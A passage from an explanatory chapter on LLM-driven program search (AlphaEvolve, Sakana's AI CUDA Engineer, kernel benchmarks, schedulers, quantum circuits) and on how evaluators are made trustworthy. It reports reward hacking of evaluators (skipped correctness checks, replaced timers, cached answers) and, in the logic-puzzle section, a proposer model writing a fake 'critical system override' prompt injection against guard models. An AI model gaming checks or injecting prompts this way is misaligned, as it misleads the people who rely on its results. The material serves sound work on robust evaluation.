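A kernel is a low-level program that performs one operation on an accelerator chip. Google trains Gemini with a kernel that multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and many details of the compiler. Engineers had written a rule by hand to choose the size. AlphaEvolve evolved a new rule, which the evaluator timed on real chips. The team had collected matrix shapes from users, and it used half of them for the search and the other half for testing.

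The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average with the new rule than with the engineers' rule, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for roughly 5 percent of training time. The work took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering. AlphaEvolve changed how the kernel divides up the work but not the mathematical operation, so a bad candidate could have been slow but not incorrect. The speed-up is unrelated to the 48-multiplication formula, although both concern matrix multiplication.

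Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's edits, and AlphaEvolve slightly sped up the training of their successors. Novikov and colleagues describe such gains as moderate and say the feedback loops take months.

AlphaEvolve had more freedom with attention, the central operation in most language models. It edited compiler-optimized code that people do not normally edit by hand. This made one attention kernel 32 percent faster and the steps before and after it 15 percent faster. These edits could have changed the result of the computation, so the evaluator compared every candidate with the original code on random inputs during the search. Random tests can miss rare errors, so human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

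The fourth case was an arithmetic circuit in Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for AI. AlphaEvolve edited the circuit's description in Verilog, a standard hardware language, and removed some unnecessary bits. The chip's designers checked that the circuit still worked correctly, which mattered more than in the other cases because errors in a chip are very expensive to fix after manufacture. Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. The benefit was modest because the design tools used later in the process had independently found the same improvement.

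### Ablations

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system to see how much each one mattered. They used two tasks, the matrix decompositions and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. On the matrix task they tested five reduced versions:

- With no evolution, the language model always received the original program.
- With no context, the prompt lacked the description of the problem.
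- With no evolution of prompts, the language model could not improve its own instructions.
- With a small model only, AlphaEvolve used a single small language model instead of the mixture.
- With no full-file evolution, it could change only the loss function, the part of the optimizer that measures error.

Every version did worse than the full system given the same amount of computing. On kissing numbers, only the versions without evolution and without context were tested, and both did worse.

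These results support two of the main changes from FunSearch, using stronger models and allowing edits to the whole file. The second fits the matrix result, where useful edits were spread over the starting values, the optimizer and the loss function. The results are weaker evidence for the value of this particular evolutionary method. Each curve averages only three runs, and the baseline without evolution always shows the model the original program. The model can therefore never build on its own successes, so almost any search that reuses good candidates should beat this baseline. Later researchers have compared such systems with stronger baselines under equal budgets.

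### Commercial release

AlphaEvolve is now a regular tool at Google. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports that engineers use it to optimize the next generation of TPUs. AlphaEvolve also improved the rules that Spanner, a Google database, uses to reorganize stored data, reducing the extra writing this causes by 20 percent. In two days it found better rules for what to keep in a cache, which had previously taken months of intensive human work.

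Outside Google, the logistics company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to improve its routes by 10.4 percent over an already optimized solution, and the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. AlphaEvolve also improved a neural network that proposes how to run a power grid, raising the share of cases in which the network found a workable solution from 14 to over 88 percent. Google chose these examples because they were successes, so they are better evidence of AlphaEvolve's range of uses than of its typical gain.

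Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026. *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available* (Mitchell, 2026) describes it as a tool for algorithmic problems with too many possible implementations for ordinary software development to explore. Early users came from logistics, semiconductors, genomics, finance and computing research. Customers provide a baseline algorithm and define how to score candidates, so they are also responsible for safeguards like Borg's check on machines.

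AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it still needs an automatic evaluator. Novikov and colleagues focused on mathematics, computer science and system optimization because a computer can usually score candidates in these fields. They excluded tasks that require manual experiments and the many questions in the natural sciences that nobody can yet simulate or automate.

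## AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how four mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Wagner work at Google DeepMind, Javier Gómez-Serrano at Brown University, and Terence Tao at the University of California, Los Angeles. They used the same engine throughout but prepared a separate evaluator and prompt for each problem, which took up to a few hours on average.

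Most of the problems involve finding how large or small some quantity can be, and AlphaEvolve can usually help improve only one of the two bounds on that quantity. For example, on the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central one, where the previous record was 592. This proves that the maximum is at least 593. Proving that no more can fit requires an argument that covers every possible arrangement, and the best proven upper bound is 868.

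AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of the 67 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Some of the problems were already solved, so AlphaEvolve could at best match the known result. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team got comparable results in a day or two, often in fields where it had no experts. The team also set out to report every problem it tried, which Davis had criticised the FunSearch paper for not doing.

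### Search mode and generalizer mode

The team used AlphaEvolve in two ways. In search mode, as in the work on matrix multiplication, each candidate is a program that looks for a good construction. The program has a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best construction it finds. Calling a language model takes far more computation than testing one graph or one set of points, so it helps if each call produces a program that can test millions of them.

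Each new program starts from the best construction so far and searches for a better one. Early in a run, selection tends to favour programs that search widely, and later it favours those that make fine adjustments. The final construction often comes from several programs run in sequence. This makes the process hard to interpret, although mathematicians can still study the construction itself.

In generalizer mode, a candidate has to solve the problem for any size $n$. The evaluator runs it on many sizes and averages the scores. The language model has access to the constructions that earlier programs made for small $n$, and the team hoped it would find a pattern in them. Showing it only small cases worked better than showing it more data.

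One simple test was the block-stacking problem, where the goal is to find how far a stack of $n$ identical blocks can extend past the edge of a table without falling. The answer is $\frac{1}{2}(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n})$ block widths, so with four blocks the top one can hang entirely past the edge. In one version, the team disguised the problem by presenting it only as a function that scores lists of numbers. AlphaEvolve found the right form of the solution in one or two iterations, but the problem is well known, so the model may have recognised it despite the disguise.

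### The Kakeya construction

One result on the finite-field Kakeya problem involved three AI systems. The problem is set in a space where every coordinate is a whole number from 0 to $p-1$, for a prime $p$, and arithmetic is modulo $p$. Each line has $p$ points. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible.

With $p=3$ in two dimensions, there are nine points and four directions. Three lines through a common point cover seven of the nine points. A line in the fourth direction that misses the common point crosses each of these three lines once, so its three points are already among the seven. The seven points therefore form a Kakeya set, and no smaller one exists.

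The team wanted a construction that works in three dimensions for infinitely many primes, so it used generalizer mode and scored each program on many large primes. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a Kakeya set with

$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3+\tfrac{7}{8}p^2-\tfrac{1}{8}$$

points. For $p=5$ this is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms but left the remainder unspecified, except that it grew no faster than a multiple of $p$. The gain is therefore small.

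A good score on many primes doesn't prove that a construction works for all of them. The team gave the program to Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, which derived the formula and a proof. The team could then compare the formula's values with the sizes of the actual sets. AlphaProof turned the argument into a formal proof in Lean, which a computer can check.

The last step was possible only because the proof was fairly elementary. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. The proof also gave only an approximate size, with no exact formula to compare with the computed sets, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. The four-dimensional construction turned out to be close to one that Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao had published in 2021. The team had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, but the language model might have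 seen it in training, so it is hard to tell how much of the construction was new to the system.

### A 112-point set and a failed search

Another problem is to choose as many points as possible on a 64×64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle, where three equally spaced points on a line also count as a triangle. An earlier AI-assisted search, PatternBoost, had found a set of 110 points. Wagner and his PatternBoost coauthors suspected that 112 was possible because the best known sets have 28 points on a 16×16 grid and 56 on a 32×32 grid. They had tried for months to find a 112-point set without success.

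The team told AlphaEvolve that the best sets probably have most of their points near the edge and are nearly symmetric about two axes, which may cross slightly off-centre. After a few days in search mode, it found a set of 112 points. A computer can easily check the result by confirming that, for each point, the distances to the other 111 are all different. On a 100×100 grid, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 160 to 164, though the team doubts that 164 is the maximum.

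On the Erdős discrepancy problem, AlphaEvolve fell well short of the best possible result even with advice. The task was to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s such that, for any step size $d$, the running total of the terms at positions $d$, $2d$, $3d$ and so on stays between −2 and 2. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached about 200 before progress slowed. When the team suggested multiplicative or nearly multiplicative sequences, it reached 380 in the same time. (In a multiplicative sequence, the term at position $mn$ is the product of the terms at $m$ and $n$ when these share no factor greater than 1.)

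That is still only a third of the optimum. Georgiev and colleagues observe that AlphaEvolve sometimes performs poorly when it has no smooth score to improve. This may have been such a case, since a sequence can satisfy every condition for hundreds of terms and then have no valid continuation. They think suggesting a SAT solver might have helped, but they did not have time to try it.

### Hints and prior knowledge

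The effect of hints was clearest for Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets. In a Nikodym set, every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Let $q$ be the number of values each coordinate can take. When $q$ is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to build a two-dimensional Nikodym set of about $q^2-q^{3/2}$ points.

Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets that left out on the order of $q\log q$ points. The team then reran the experiment and told it that a set of about $q^2-q^{3/2}$ points was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of $q^{3/2}$ points, and eventually matched the known result. For $q=101^2$, ignoring constant factors, this is eleven times as many points left out as before. The hint did not explain how to build such a set, so its effect was to change which ideas the language model tried.

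In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a Nikodym set built from complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse with Deep Think. Tao replaced them by hand with simpler surfaces and added probabilistic arguments, which gave a better construction. It leaves out about $2.44\,p^2\log p$ points, compared with about $2p^2\log p$ for a random construction. *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (Tao, 2025) describes the final proofs as entirely human, with initial ideas inspired by AlphaEvolve and Deep Think.

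Other problems needed more specific help. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to some limit. AlphaEvolve could not improve on the known bound for these sets until the team showed it code for a classical construction called Singer difference sets. It then lowered the bound from 2.6571 to 2.6390. In the study, experts in a problem's field always got much better results than other users.

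Some of the fastest successes came from the language model's memory. The Hausdorff–Young inequality compares the size of a function with that of its Fourier transform, and the Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve, is known to be the extreme case. AlphaEvolve proposed the Gaussian immediately or within two iterations. A conventional optimizer would have produced a list of numbers resembling a Gaussian, without identifying the function.

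For another solved problem, the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, the team used a reformulation that the language model apparently did not connect with the literature. Search mode reached only 1.5080, while the true constant is about 1.5675. This suggests that prior knowledge mattered a great deal, but the comparison isn't clean, because the extreme cases are also much less obvious than those of the first inequality.

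The choice of language model mattered more on some problems than on others. A cheap model beat the published record for a few dollars on a problem about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, although it needed about twice as many calls as an expensive model. The cheap model could not find the most elaborate Nikodym sets, however.

The search also exposed a mistake by the mathematicians. They thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants made a certain inequality about polynomials true, and asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that ruled out all the others. Some of the pairs they expected to rule out survived. The team had overlooked the effect of requiring the polynomial's roots to sum to zero, which is impossible for an odd number of non-zero real roots of equal size. The useful information here was in the scores, which suggested two new inequalities. Another mathematician,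 Tang, later proved both.

### Tiling an Olympiad grid

Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles needed to cover all but exactly one square in each row and column of a 2025×2025 grid. For an $n \times n$ grid, an easy construction uses $2n-2$ tiles. When $n$ is a perfect square, the minimum is $n+2\sqrt{n}-3$, so a 36×36 grid needs 45 tiles instead of 70.

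The team asked AlphaEvolve for a program that works for every $n$. The evaluator counted the tiles, penalised each row or column with the wrong number of uncovered squares, and gave an infinite penalty for overlaps. It tested programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found programs that are optimal for all of these. On other grids, the program the team examined was only sometimes optimal.

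The prompt had specified all sizes, but failing at $n=37$ did not lower a program's score. The best construction for perfect squares also differs somewhat from the one that works for every $n$, so selection did not favor the general solution. Scoring programs on a few other sizes would have revealed the problem. The restriction to perfect squares was harmless for the original question because 2025 is $45^2$.

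The result was still useful because Deep Think had failed to find the construction. AlphaEvolve could not prove that fewer tiles are impossible, which is the harder half of the Olympiad problem.

Testing many sizes can also mislead if they are all too small. In one experiment, the team sought sets of $N$ numbers modulo a prime $p$, with $N$ close to $\sqrt{p}$, that produce few distinct sums and few distinct products. For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve slightly beat the known rate of $N^{3/2}$. The mathematicians concluded that, even at this size, the improvement was an effect of small numbers and would become negligible as $p$ grew.

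### Loopholes in the evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues use the term "cheating phenomenon" for cases where AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in an evaluator. One common cause was an evaluator that checked a condition only at sample points when the condition had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator samples it at multiples of 0.1. The function $-|\sin(10\pi x)|$ would pass, because it is zero at every sample and negative everywhere between them.

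The team had a related problem in its first experiment, before it developed search mode. AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate to get an impossibly high score. In later experiments of this kind, the team allowed only step functions with fixed step widths, which made the estimate harder to exploit.

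Tao writes in a blog post, *math discovery at scale* (2025), that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating" exploits in verification code. One geometry task was to find a convex polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others. The first evaluator accepted distances that were only approximately equal. The final evaluator divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so that programs could not improve their scores by placing corners almost on top of each other. AlphaEvolve found no such polygon.

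Exact checks can close some of these gaps, but they take longer. For one problem, the team compared a fast evaluator it called "leaky", which used ordinary computer arithmetic, with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. The leaky one is tempting because a search that scores thousands of programs benefits from speed.

A language model inside the evaluator created a different kind of loophole. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve evolved programs to identify hidden functions. A correct guess earned 1,000 units, and the game ended after five wrong guesses. A program could spend 1 unit to get the function's value at a point, or 10 to put a simple question to an "oracle", a language model with access to the function. For another 10 units, it could consult a second model that had no access to the function but could write code to search for it.

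At first this worked as intended. Programs queried the oracle about whether the function was periodic or a polynomial, then passed the answers to the second model. But scoring one program on about a hundred functions took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the team could afford only a very cheap model. The oracle had instructions never to reveal the function, but when a question was phrased the right way, it sometimes gave the formula away by beginning its reply with a remark that it was easy to decide whether $1/(x+6)$ is periodic. The best programs were then the ones that extracted the formula fastest.

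The team responded by limiting the oracle's answers to "yes" and "no" and treating any other reply as "yes", which removed the leak. The oracle still gave many wrong answers, especially about complicated functions. The evolved programs beat a version without language models but were less reliable than the team had hoped.

### The logic puzzle

The second experiment with a language model in the evaluator used a puzzle with three doors and three guards. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard is an angel who always tells the truth, another is a devil who always lies, and the third is a gatekeeper who tells the truth only about the prize behind Door A. The player doesn't know which guard is which, and may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. The team invented this puzzle because Gemini seemed to know the answers to several published puzzles.

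There are six ways to arrange the guards and six ways to arrange the prizes, so the evaluator played all 36 combinations and averaged the winnings. Three cheap language models played the guards. Each received the facts and the rules for its role, then answered the candidate program's questions. Opening a door at random earns $70 on average.

AlphaEvolve started with a strategy worse than random and found a perfect one within minutes. The player uses a standard trick from such puzzles and asks a guard, "If I asked you whether the $110 is behind Door A, would you say yes?" The angel answers truthfully. The devil would lie about the prize and must also lie about what he would say, so the two lies cancel. The gatekeeper either tells the truth both times or lies both times, so that answer is also correct. If the answer is "yes", the player opens Door A. Otherwise, the player asks a second question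 to decide between B and C.

This strategy should earn $110 every time, but it averaged $83. The cheap models playing the guards often got the nested question wrong, so the strategy earned only about a third of the possible gain over guessing, even though its logic was perfect. AlphaEvolve's language model correctly wrote in its reasoning that the main problem was how the guards interpreted the questions, and it began to rewrite them.

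| What the program asked the guard | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| The nested question | $83 |
| The nested question, reworded | $93 |
| The nested question, with an instruction to listen carefully | $94 |
| For an "objective fact-check" of where the $110 is | $96 |
| To answer as if it were the angel | $98 |
| To act as the angel because of a system error | $103 |
| To drop its role and all its rules because of a "critical system override" | $110 |

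The first three questions worked within the puzzle's rules. When they did not reach the maximum score, the language model noted that the guards were language models playing a role. It proposed attacking "the framework of the simulation itself" through "prompt injection" (writing text that makes another model disregard its instructions). In the last prompt, it told the guard to answer truthfully regardless of its previous rules, then asked where the money was.

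Each score comes from only 36 games, so some of the smaller differences in the table could be chance. The rise from $83 to $110 is too large for that, and the final program won the top prize in every game. However, the final program was an exploit, because a devil who followed the rules would have lied in reply to its question. The $83 program would still have worked against such a devil.

The objective created pressure to keep changing the questions, because the honest strategy was still losing $27 a game. It contained nothing about language models or how to manipulate them. That knowledge came from the proposer, as did the method for making a liar's lies cancel out. Random edits would have been very unlikely to produce a fake system override. The prompt injection also depended on the programs being able to send the guards any text. If ordinary code had computed the guards' answers, the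 perfect strategy would have scored $110 and prompt injection would have gained nothing, but such code could not have interpreted free-form English questions.

### Beyond AlphaEvolve

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were within reach but that nobody had spent the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a new and deep insight. They suggest that mathematicians could use it to sort problems by difficulty, calling those it fails to solve "AlphaEvolve-hard". In Google DeepMind's review of AlphaEvolve's first year, Tao says that mathematicians can now use it to quickly test a possible inequality for counterexamples before trying to prove it.

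People can still get unexpected insights from its output. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for pairs of permutations with a large "d-invariant", a measure of the complexity of the structure between them. Quanta Magazine reports that AlphaEvolve wrote about 50 lines of code. When the number of items was a power of 2, the program shortened to about five lines, from which the group worked out that the structures were high-dimensional cubes, which nobody had asked for or known were there.

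General-purpose language models have since solved much deeper problems by other means. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) lists several from mid-2026 onward, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 research problems resolved in 2026. For half of them, the published solutions credit an AI system with the key mathematics. The 110 include Sendov's conjecture, which was also one of the 67 problems tried with AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve had only recovered known examples for it.

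The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. AlphaEvolve could search for a zero that violates the hypothesis, but checking any finite number of zeros would not prove it. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, whose checker works for any theorem and needs no problem-specific scoring function. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written checker found no errors.

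A proof checker can also accept a proof of the wrong theorem if the formal statement differs from the intended one. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore covers the statement as well as the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had exactly that statement.

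## Faster low-level programs, checked by tests or by proof

Many searches start from a program that already works and look for a faster one that does the same thing. The original program makes the evaluator easier to write because it supplies the right answer for any input. The evaluator still has to check that a candidate computes the same function and measure how fast it runs, and either step can go wrong. A proof of correctness covers every input, not just the ones tested. Human experts confirmed that AlphaEvolve's attention kernels were correct for every input, but other searches for faster GPU code have often relied on tests alone.

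### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search for faster GPU kernels. Language models translated operations from the machine-learning library PyTorch into CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs, and then repeatedly rewrote the faster versions. Sakana AI said the kernels could run 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

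Sakana AI had published the kernels, so other people could time them. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, one X user measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a subtle mistake in the company's code. On 22 February the company issued a correction, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces. The company thanked a tester who posts as @main_horse and admitted that the search had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator, which let some kernels skip the correctness check.

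The faulty kernels apparently reused memory that still held an earlier result. Software that manages GPU memory normally reassigns released memory without erasing it. Suppose the PyTorch version stores the answer, 12, in a block of memory and then releases the block. The candidate kernel requests memory for its own answer, is given the same block and writes nothing there. The evaluator reads 12 from the block and marks the kernel correct. The kernel is also very fast because it skips the calculation. As with the packing program that drops items, a search can find this shortcut by deleting code.

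Sakana AI's researchers later found that the tasks were also flawed. They came from KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 PyTorch tasks, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already noted problems in about 40 of them. Some have outputs that barely change from one random input to the next, or that are so small that rounding errors can exceed them. For example, if every correct output is within 0.001 of zero and the evaluator tolerates errors of that size, a kernel that always returns zero will pass.

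Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a version of the search on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded the flawed tasks, the average fell to 1.49. Some exploits had shown speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

The same paper introduced a replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel on several input configurations and starting values and measures its running time in more than one way. On this benchmark the search still found kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch for running a network, though it gained less on training calculations. Each kernel cost about $5 in language-model fees and took under two hours on four GPUs. The search had timed candidates on a single input shape, so some of the gains depended on that shape. Kernels for layer normalisation,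 a common rescaling step, lost performance on other shapes, while those for a block of an image classifier kept their advantage.

Lange and colleagues also had language models review each kernel before it ran. Each reviewer looked for one kind of error and was right 73 to 82 percent of the time. For the simpler group of kernels, the reviews raised the share of valid candidates from 55–70 percent to 80–85 percent. They save GPU time but are too unreliable to replace the tests.

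Sakana AI's original archive of about 30,000 kernels is still useful to other researchers once they filter it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares a newer system with the archive on 59 tasks. For each task, its reviewers started with the fastest supposedly correct kernel and worked down the list, rejecting any that gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch.

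### How common invalid speed-ups are

A speed-up can be misleading even without an exploit. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models of spring 2026 five attempts at each KernelBench task, without a search loop, and kept the fastest correct kernel. Under the usual rules, kernels from the best model, GPT-5.5, ran 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. Under stricter rules, they ran only 0.88 times as fast.

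Most of that drop came from a fairer baseline. Recent Nvidia GPUs have special units for multiplying matrices, and PyTorch users can turn them on for 32-bit numbers with one setting, which slightly reduces precision. The standard benchmark left this setting off, so a kernel that used the special units seemed much faster than PyTorch even if it contained no new idea. The fairer baseline alone affected 21.2 percent of the tasks.

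Hidden tests alone affected another 11.6 percent. These tests multiplied the standard inputs by 3, 0.01 or −1. Multiplying by −1 caught a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard inputs were all between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. When an input had the same shape as the test data, the kernel returned it unchanged, for a speed-up of 374 times. It did the calculation properly on any other shape, so testing more shapes would have missed the exploit.

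The hidden tests missed a few exploits too. Two language models reviewed the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch and both flagged six as suspect, and a manual check confirmed four of them. On three other tasks, no test could catch a kernel that returns zeros without calculating anything, because the PyTorch code itself outputs zero for every input. Such a kernel is correct on these tasks and could even be proved correct. Zhang and colleagues dropped all three tasks.

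Language models can still write fast kernels. PyTorch uses the special units by default for a common 16-bit number format, and even in that format, GPT-5.5's kernels for chains of operations ran 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch.

Agents that keep working on a kernel can find exploits in the timing as well as in the inputs. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions, 14.5 percent of the total. The table shows the most common reasons.

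| What the candidate did | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated in lower precision than the task required, then converted the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced functions that measure running time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Put work on a separate GPU queue that the timer did not cover | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saved the answer during the correctness check and returned it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

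Lower precision is the mildest of these, because the kernel does run faster and some users might accept the less precise result. The other three shorten the measured time without reducing the computation required.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) found far fewer suspicious submissions, 54 out of 10,633, with an evaluator built to resist such tricks. It changes the inputs between timed runs, so a saved answer is wrong the next time, and draws the inputs for the final grade from a secret seed. Other guards check for forbidden operations in the code and for speed-ups that the hardware could not deliver. They stopped two programs that were supposed to run on an ordinary processor but loaded code onto the GPU. When the researchers weakened the guards, agents exploited the gaps. The low rate therefore reflects the evaluator more than the agents, and it is hard to compare with the 14.5 percent because the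 tasks and definitions differ.

*KernelAudit* (2026) audited kernels from several published collections, and only 22 of the 132 in its main comparison passed. The speed-ups mostly held up, though, with the median kernel achieving 93.5 percent of its published figure when the auditors timed it. The paper warns that a failed audit does not show that the violation caused the speed-up. The 110 failures are good evidence that the original tests were too weak, but they do little to show that those kernels' speed-ups are fake.

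### Load balancers and schedulers

Code that schedules jobs or routes data looks easier to check. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that such code suits automated search because anyone can verify, for example, that a load balancer has assigned every task. They tried three open-source search systems, OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve, on ten problems from current research on computer systems, mostly using simulators to evaluate the programs. A typical run of 100 iterations took a few hours. The table gives some of the results.

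| Task | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading a model's experts across GPUs | same balance, calculated 13 times faster | up to $15 |
| Placing models on GPUs | 20.9% cheaper than the published method | up to $15 |
| Reordering tables for a language model | similar reuse of earlier work, 3.9 times faster | up to $20 |
| Ordering database transactions | 60% better than a greedy method | up to $20 |
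| Moving data between clouds | no improvement | up to $15 |

These gains are impressive for what they cost, though the size of some is unclear. For a scheduler that runs jobs on cheap, interruptible cloud machines in one region, the paper reports an improvement of up to 35 percent in one passage and up to 16 percent, with an average of 7 percent, in another.

The first task in the table concerns mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks called experts and send each piece of text to only a few of them. Heavily used experts need copies on several GPUs. GEPA found a solution that sets the number of copies with Hamilton's method, a way of dividing seats in a legislature. Suppose there is room for eight copies and three experts handle 50, 30 and 20 percent of the load. Their exact shares are 4, 2.4 and 1.6 copies. Hamilton's method rounds these down to 4, 2 and 1, then gives the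 remaining copy to the expert with the largest fraction left over, so the experts get 4, 2 and 2 copies. This avoids a slow search through possible allocations.

Search also found an exploit in load balancing, where one evolved program gave zero weight to 97 percent of the experts. This made an even balance easy to reach, but the model needs those experts. As Cheng and colleagues say, it is simple to check that a balancer has covered all the work, but the evaluator has to include that check.

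Searches also produced more exploits when the language model could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only limited edits, probably because a complete rewrite can drop a necessary step that a small edit would have left alone. AlphaEvolve did better on matrix multiplication when it could change more of the file, but it made those changes as separate edits within marked blocks. A search can therefore be allowed to change much of a program without rewriting it all at once.

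### A cache that kept everything

A single deleted expression caused a similar problem in a search described in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026). When a language model reads a prompt, it stores numbers called keys and values for every token (a word or part of a word). For long prompts, this cache can take up more memory than the model itself. Poudel and colleagues used OpenEvolve to find a rule for discarding most of the cache while losing as little accuracy as possible.

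Each candidate scored the tokens, sorted them and kept the $k$ highest. In Python, `[-k:]` selects the last $k$ items of a list. If a prompt has five tokens, the budget is two and the sorted order is 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, then `[-2:]` keeps tokens 2 and 3. In one run, a mutation removed this expression, so the program returned all five tokens. A model with its full cache answers well, so the candidate got a high score without compressing anything. The evaluator measured accuracy but did not enforce the length of the list.

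Poudel and colleagues then tightened the rules for output. A program that selects individual tokens must now return exactly the permitted number, with no repeats and no positions outside the prompt. Programs that keep tokens in blocks have a slightly looser rule, because their totals depend on the block size. The evaluator treats output that breaks these rules as invalid and gives it no quality score.

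The rule they finally adopted gives token $t$ the score

$$s(t)=0.55\,L(t)+0.30\,D(t)+0.15\,M(t),$$

where $L$ is the attention the token receives from the last 32 positions, $D$ is the average attention in its neighbourhood, and $M$ is the most attention it receives from any one group of the model's attention heads. All three are rescaled before the rule combines them. With 88 percent of the cache discarded, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 84.6 on a test of finding information in long prompts, compared with 69.2 for the best existing method in the comparison. The rule did worse than some alternatives at understanding long documents.

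Evolution contributed little to the final formula. Earlier versions had stalled at 83.6 with only 12 percent of the cache discarded, and a later one fell about 40 points behind existing methods when it discarded 83 percent. So the researchers changed the available signals and ran the search at the higher compression level. Their new starting program scored about 91.2 before any evolution, and the search raised this to 91.4 by adjusting the three weights. Poudel and colleagues do not claim that the search could have found the rule from a very different starting point.

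### Quantum circuits that ordinary computers can check

Testing is much harder for quantum circuits. A quantum circuit applies a sequence of gates to qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. In general, each extra qubit doubles the memory an ordinary computer needs to simulate the circuit exactly. Many useful circuits would need thousands of qubits, and no quantum computer can yet run them either. Designers still want to reduce the resources these circuits need, mainly by using fewer qubits and fewer of the gates that take many resources to protect from errors.

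One solution is to search only among circuits with a structure that ordinary computers can check. In *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*, Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026) recommend this for subroutines that use most of a larger algorithm's resources, such as calculating $1/\sqrt{x}$ in simulations of electric forces.

In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary search with a separate evaluator on eight such tasks. In seven, the new circuits used fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive type, than the best known designs. In the eighth, the search found a new way to compute inverses in modular arithmetic. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) adds that its model worked largely on its own from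 plain-language specifications. Some tasks of this kind allow a small probability of error, so a circuit can leave out parts that only rare inputs need. This is legitimate when the objective permits it, but would be an exploit if the objective required a correct answer for every input.

The evaluator can also contain mistakes. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026), an agent and a researcher build an exact verifier together, then test it on a solved case, on published results and on deliberately broken solutions. Other agents start searching only after these tests, and they cannot change the verifier. In three problems from quantum simulation, this approach reduced the computing resources required by up to 73 percent.

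### Proofs instead of tests

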